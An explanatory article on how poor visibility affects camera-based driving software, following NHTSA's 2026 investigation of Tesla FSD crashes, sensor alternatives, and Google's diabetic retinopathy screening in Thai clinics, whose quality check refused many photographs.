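NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an alleged defect in which the software fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres during a driver's 1.5-second reaction time, then needs roughly another 55 metres to stop on a dry road. The driver therefore needs a warning about 100 metres before a stationary obstacle to stop in time.

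Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's account does not establish whether the cameras recorded too little of those vehicles or the software misinterpreted the images.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. After its own analysis, Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it was concerned about both the original and the updated software, and it listed six more recent incidents to examine.

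During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of an image processed for human viewing. This could help if the processing had turned two slightly different readings into the same white. But it can't recover a difference between pixels that have both reached their maximum, and it doesn't remove fog.

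NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for tests of the method, a list of the cars that use it, and the number of images of fog, glare and airborne dust that Tesla used to train two versions of its detection software. The last request suggests that the software itself learns from examples, in which case distribution shift could affect it too. A detector trained on few images of dust might not recognise a dust cloud as a problem.

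False alarms make the detector harder to design. If it checked the view once a second and wrongly raised an alarm 1% of the time, a driver in clear weather would get 36 false warnings an hour. NHTSA asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real problems. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to miss, and NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

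Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, false detections and the details of each crash, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

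### What the crash records leave out

The nine incidents recorded among millions of cars can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than an unassisted driver in poor light. Nobody has published how far those cars drove in fog or glare, so there is no way to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by visibility. There is also no comparison group of people who drove the same roads in the same conditions without FSD.

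The count is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing. Crash records also leave out system failures where the driver took over in time to prevent a crash.

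Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal records, but redactions leave the public with even less information about them than the regulator has. The fact that a driver-assistance system was engaged doesn't mean that it caused the crash or that visibility was poor.

The cause of a crash can be hard to establish. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. When Digital Trends reported the crash, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had established that the flares or flashing lights had affected the cameras.

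Drivers' expectations may contribute as well. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the view disappears.

### How people drive in sun and fog

People also have more crashes in some kinds of light, which complicates Musk's argument that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. In 2017 Donald Redelmeier and Sheharyar Raza studied 6,962 patients treated at a Canadian hospital after life-threatening crashes. They compared the weather at the time of each crash with the weather at the same place and hour one week earlier and one week later. The risk of such a crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight than in normal weather.

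Glare is only one possible reason for the increase, which was greatest in the early afternoon, when the sun is usually too high to shine straight into a driver's eyes. Redelmeier and Raza suggested that bright light may also make drivers misjudge speed and distance. More people may drive on sunny days, but the researchers thought this could not easily explain the result.

The US Federal Highway Administration reported an average of about 25,000 crashes and 460 deaths a year in fog between 2007 and 2016. Like the Tesla figures, these numbers don't give a risk per kilometre. Simulator experiments provide conflicting evidence about how fog affects drivers' speed. Robert Snowden and colleagues reported in 1998 that people drove faster as simulated fog thickened, apparently because low contrast made the road seem to pass more slowly. In 2012 Paolo Pretto and colleagues found that people slowed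 down in more realistic fog, which hid distant objects more than near ones.

A driver's eyes adapt to bright light, and a driver who notices that they can't see can also lower a visor, move their head or slow down. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software fails to detect poor visibility. None of these studies of people included a camera-based system, so they don't show whether people or such systems do better in the same glare or fog.

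### Radar, lidar and better cameras

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. Car radars use waves about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog much more easily than light does. Radar also measures distance and speed directly, and sun glare doesn't affect it. But it gives a coarse picture, and a stationary car can be hard to distinguish from a bridge or a roadside sign.

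Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light and produces a more detailed picture. Thick fog scatters that light, and all four lidars that Mario Bijelic and colleagues tested in a fog chamber in 2018 had serious trouble in dense fog. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that poor visibility has little effect on either kind of sensor, which understates the effect of thick fog on lidar.

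Musk argued, in remarks quoted by Jalopnik, that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than useful information. Using two sensors does pose a problem, because the system has to decide which to rely on when they disagree. If radar detects an obstacle that isn't there and the car brakes, the extra sensor has made the drive less safe. NHTSA nevertheless considers a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

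In 2020, Bijelic and colleagues proposed a way to handle such disagreements. Their network combines cameras, lidar and radar, and weights each sensor by how much information its current reading contains, so a camera image that fog has turned almost uniformly grey has little influence. They tested the method on recordings from 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. It detected objects in bad weather better than the alternatives they tried, although they had trained it only on clear-weather data.

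High-dynamic-range cameras address glare in the sensor. One common type combines a long exposure, which records dark objects, with a short one, which keeps bright areas below the sensor's maximum. Some car cameras can cover brightnesses that differ by a factor of a million, compared with a few thousand for an ordinary sensor. But an object that moves between the exposures can leave a double image, and the camera can't remove the light that a dirty windscreen scatters across the picture.

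Where the sensor has recorded a faint difference, software can amplify it. Cells in the visual cortex seem to do something similar through divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring cells scales down each cell's response:

```
new response = response / (constant + average response of neighbours)
```

If an edge filter's responses equal the differences between car and road in the table, and its neighbours respond equally strongly, normalisation with a constant of 0.01 raises the response from 0.2 to 0.95 in clear air and from 0.025 to 0.71 in fog. Fog then reduces the response by only a quarter, instead of by seven eighths. But normalisation also amplifies noise, so it can't help once the noise is larger than the difference.

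In a 2023 paper, Pablo Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added this operation to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The modified network labelled the scenes more accurately than the same network without normalisation, and its advantage was larger in thicker fog. The fog was added by computer to photographs taken in clear weather, so the result is only indirect evidence about real roads.

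### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tested its screening system there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

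For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. A bright room can be worse than a dim one, because the camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in bright light and lets less of the flash through. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that they could darken. At the others, photographs often had blurred or dark areas.

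The system refused photographs below a certain quality so that it wouldn't base a diagnosis on them. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that it refused more than a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs were refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a refused photograph, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said they could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

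An accuracy figure can hide this problem if it leaves out the photographs a system rejects. *Deep learning versus human graders*, an earlier Thai test, measured accuracy on 25,326 gradable images, meaning images good enough to diagnose. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 76% of all photographs.

A stricter quality check isn't always better. Suppose nurses take 1,000 photographs, of which 900 are good enough to diagnose from and 100 are not. The check scores the quality of each photograph and rejects any that score below a threshold.

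| Threshold | Good photographs refused | Poor photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 50 |
| High | 130 | 5 |

With the high threshold, the check rejects 225 photographs, more than half of them good enough to use. With the low threshold, it accepts ten times as many poor photographs, and disease could go unnoticed in any of them. Google's check was cautious, so patients had to make extra journeys. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system makes the opposite error, where a missed warning can cause a crash within seconds. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate check could reduce both.

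Unlike a car, a clinic has time to get a second opinion. During the study described in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the team stopped automatically sending patients to another clinic when the system refused their photographs. Eye specialists reviewed the photographs and the patients' medical records instead. Clinicians don't always agree on which photographs are usable, so there is no single correct threshold for the system to match.

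### Eye screening since 2020

Later results from Thailand were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The system detected 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. The Tesla records lack this kind of matched comparison. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, but that figure combines disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs, so it doesn't show how much the share of refused images had changed.

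Eye drops that widen the pupil can improve the photographs. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* (2023) summarises a US study of another screening system, in which 45% of 1,052 patients needed their pupils dilated. With dilation where necessary, 91.7% of all patients had usable photographs. Without dilation, 61.9% of patients under 70 had usable photographs, compared with 31.0% of older patients.

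Dilation takes time, blurs the patient's sight for a few hours and isn't always possible. In poorer countries, briefly trained workers often use handheld cameras without dilation, which reduces the share of usable photographs by about 20%, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. A researcher suggested to MDedge after a trial in US primary care that robotic cameras might avoid some operator errors.

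Automated screening has spread despite these problems. The US regulator cleared the first such system in 2018, and Retinal Physician lists three in its 2026 overview. Google reported in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that its system had screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide. Thailand's health ministry is sponsoring a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that includes screening by both AI and healthcare staff.
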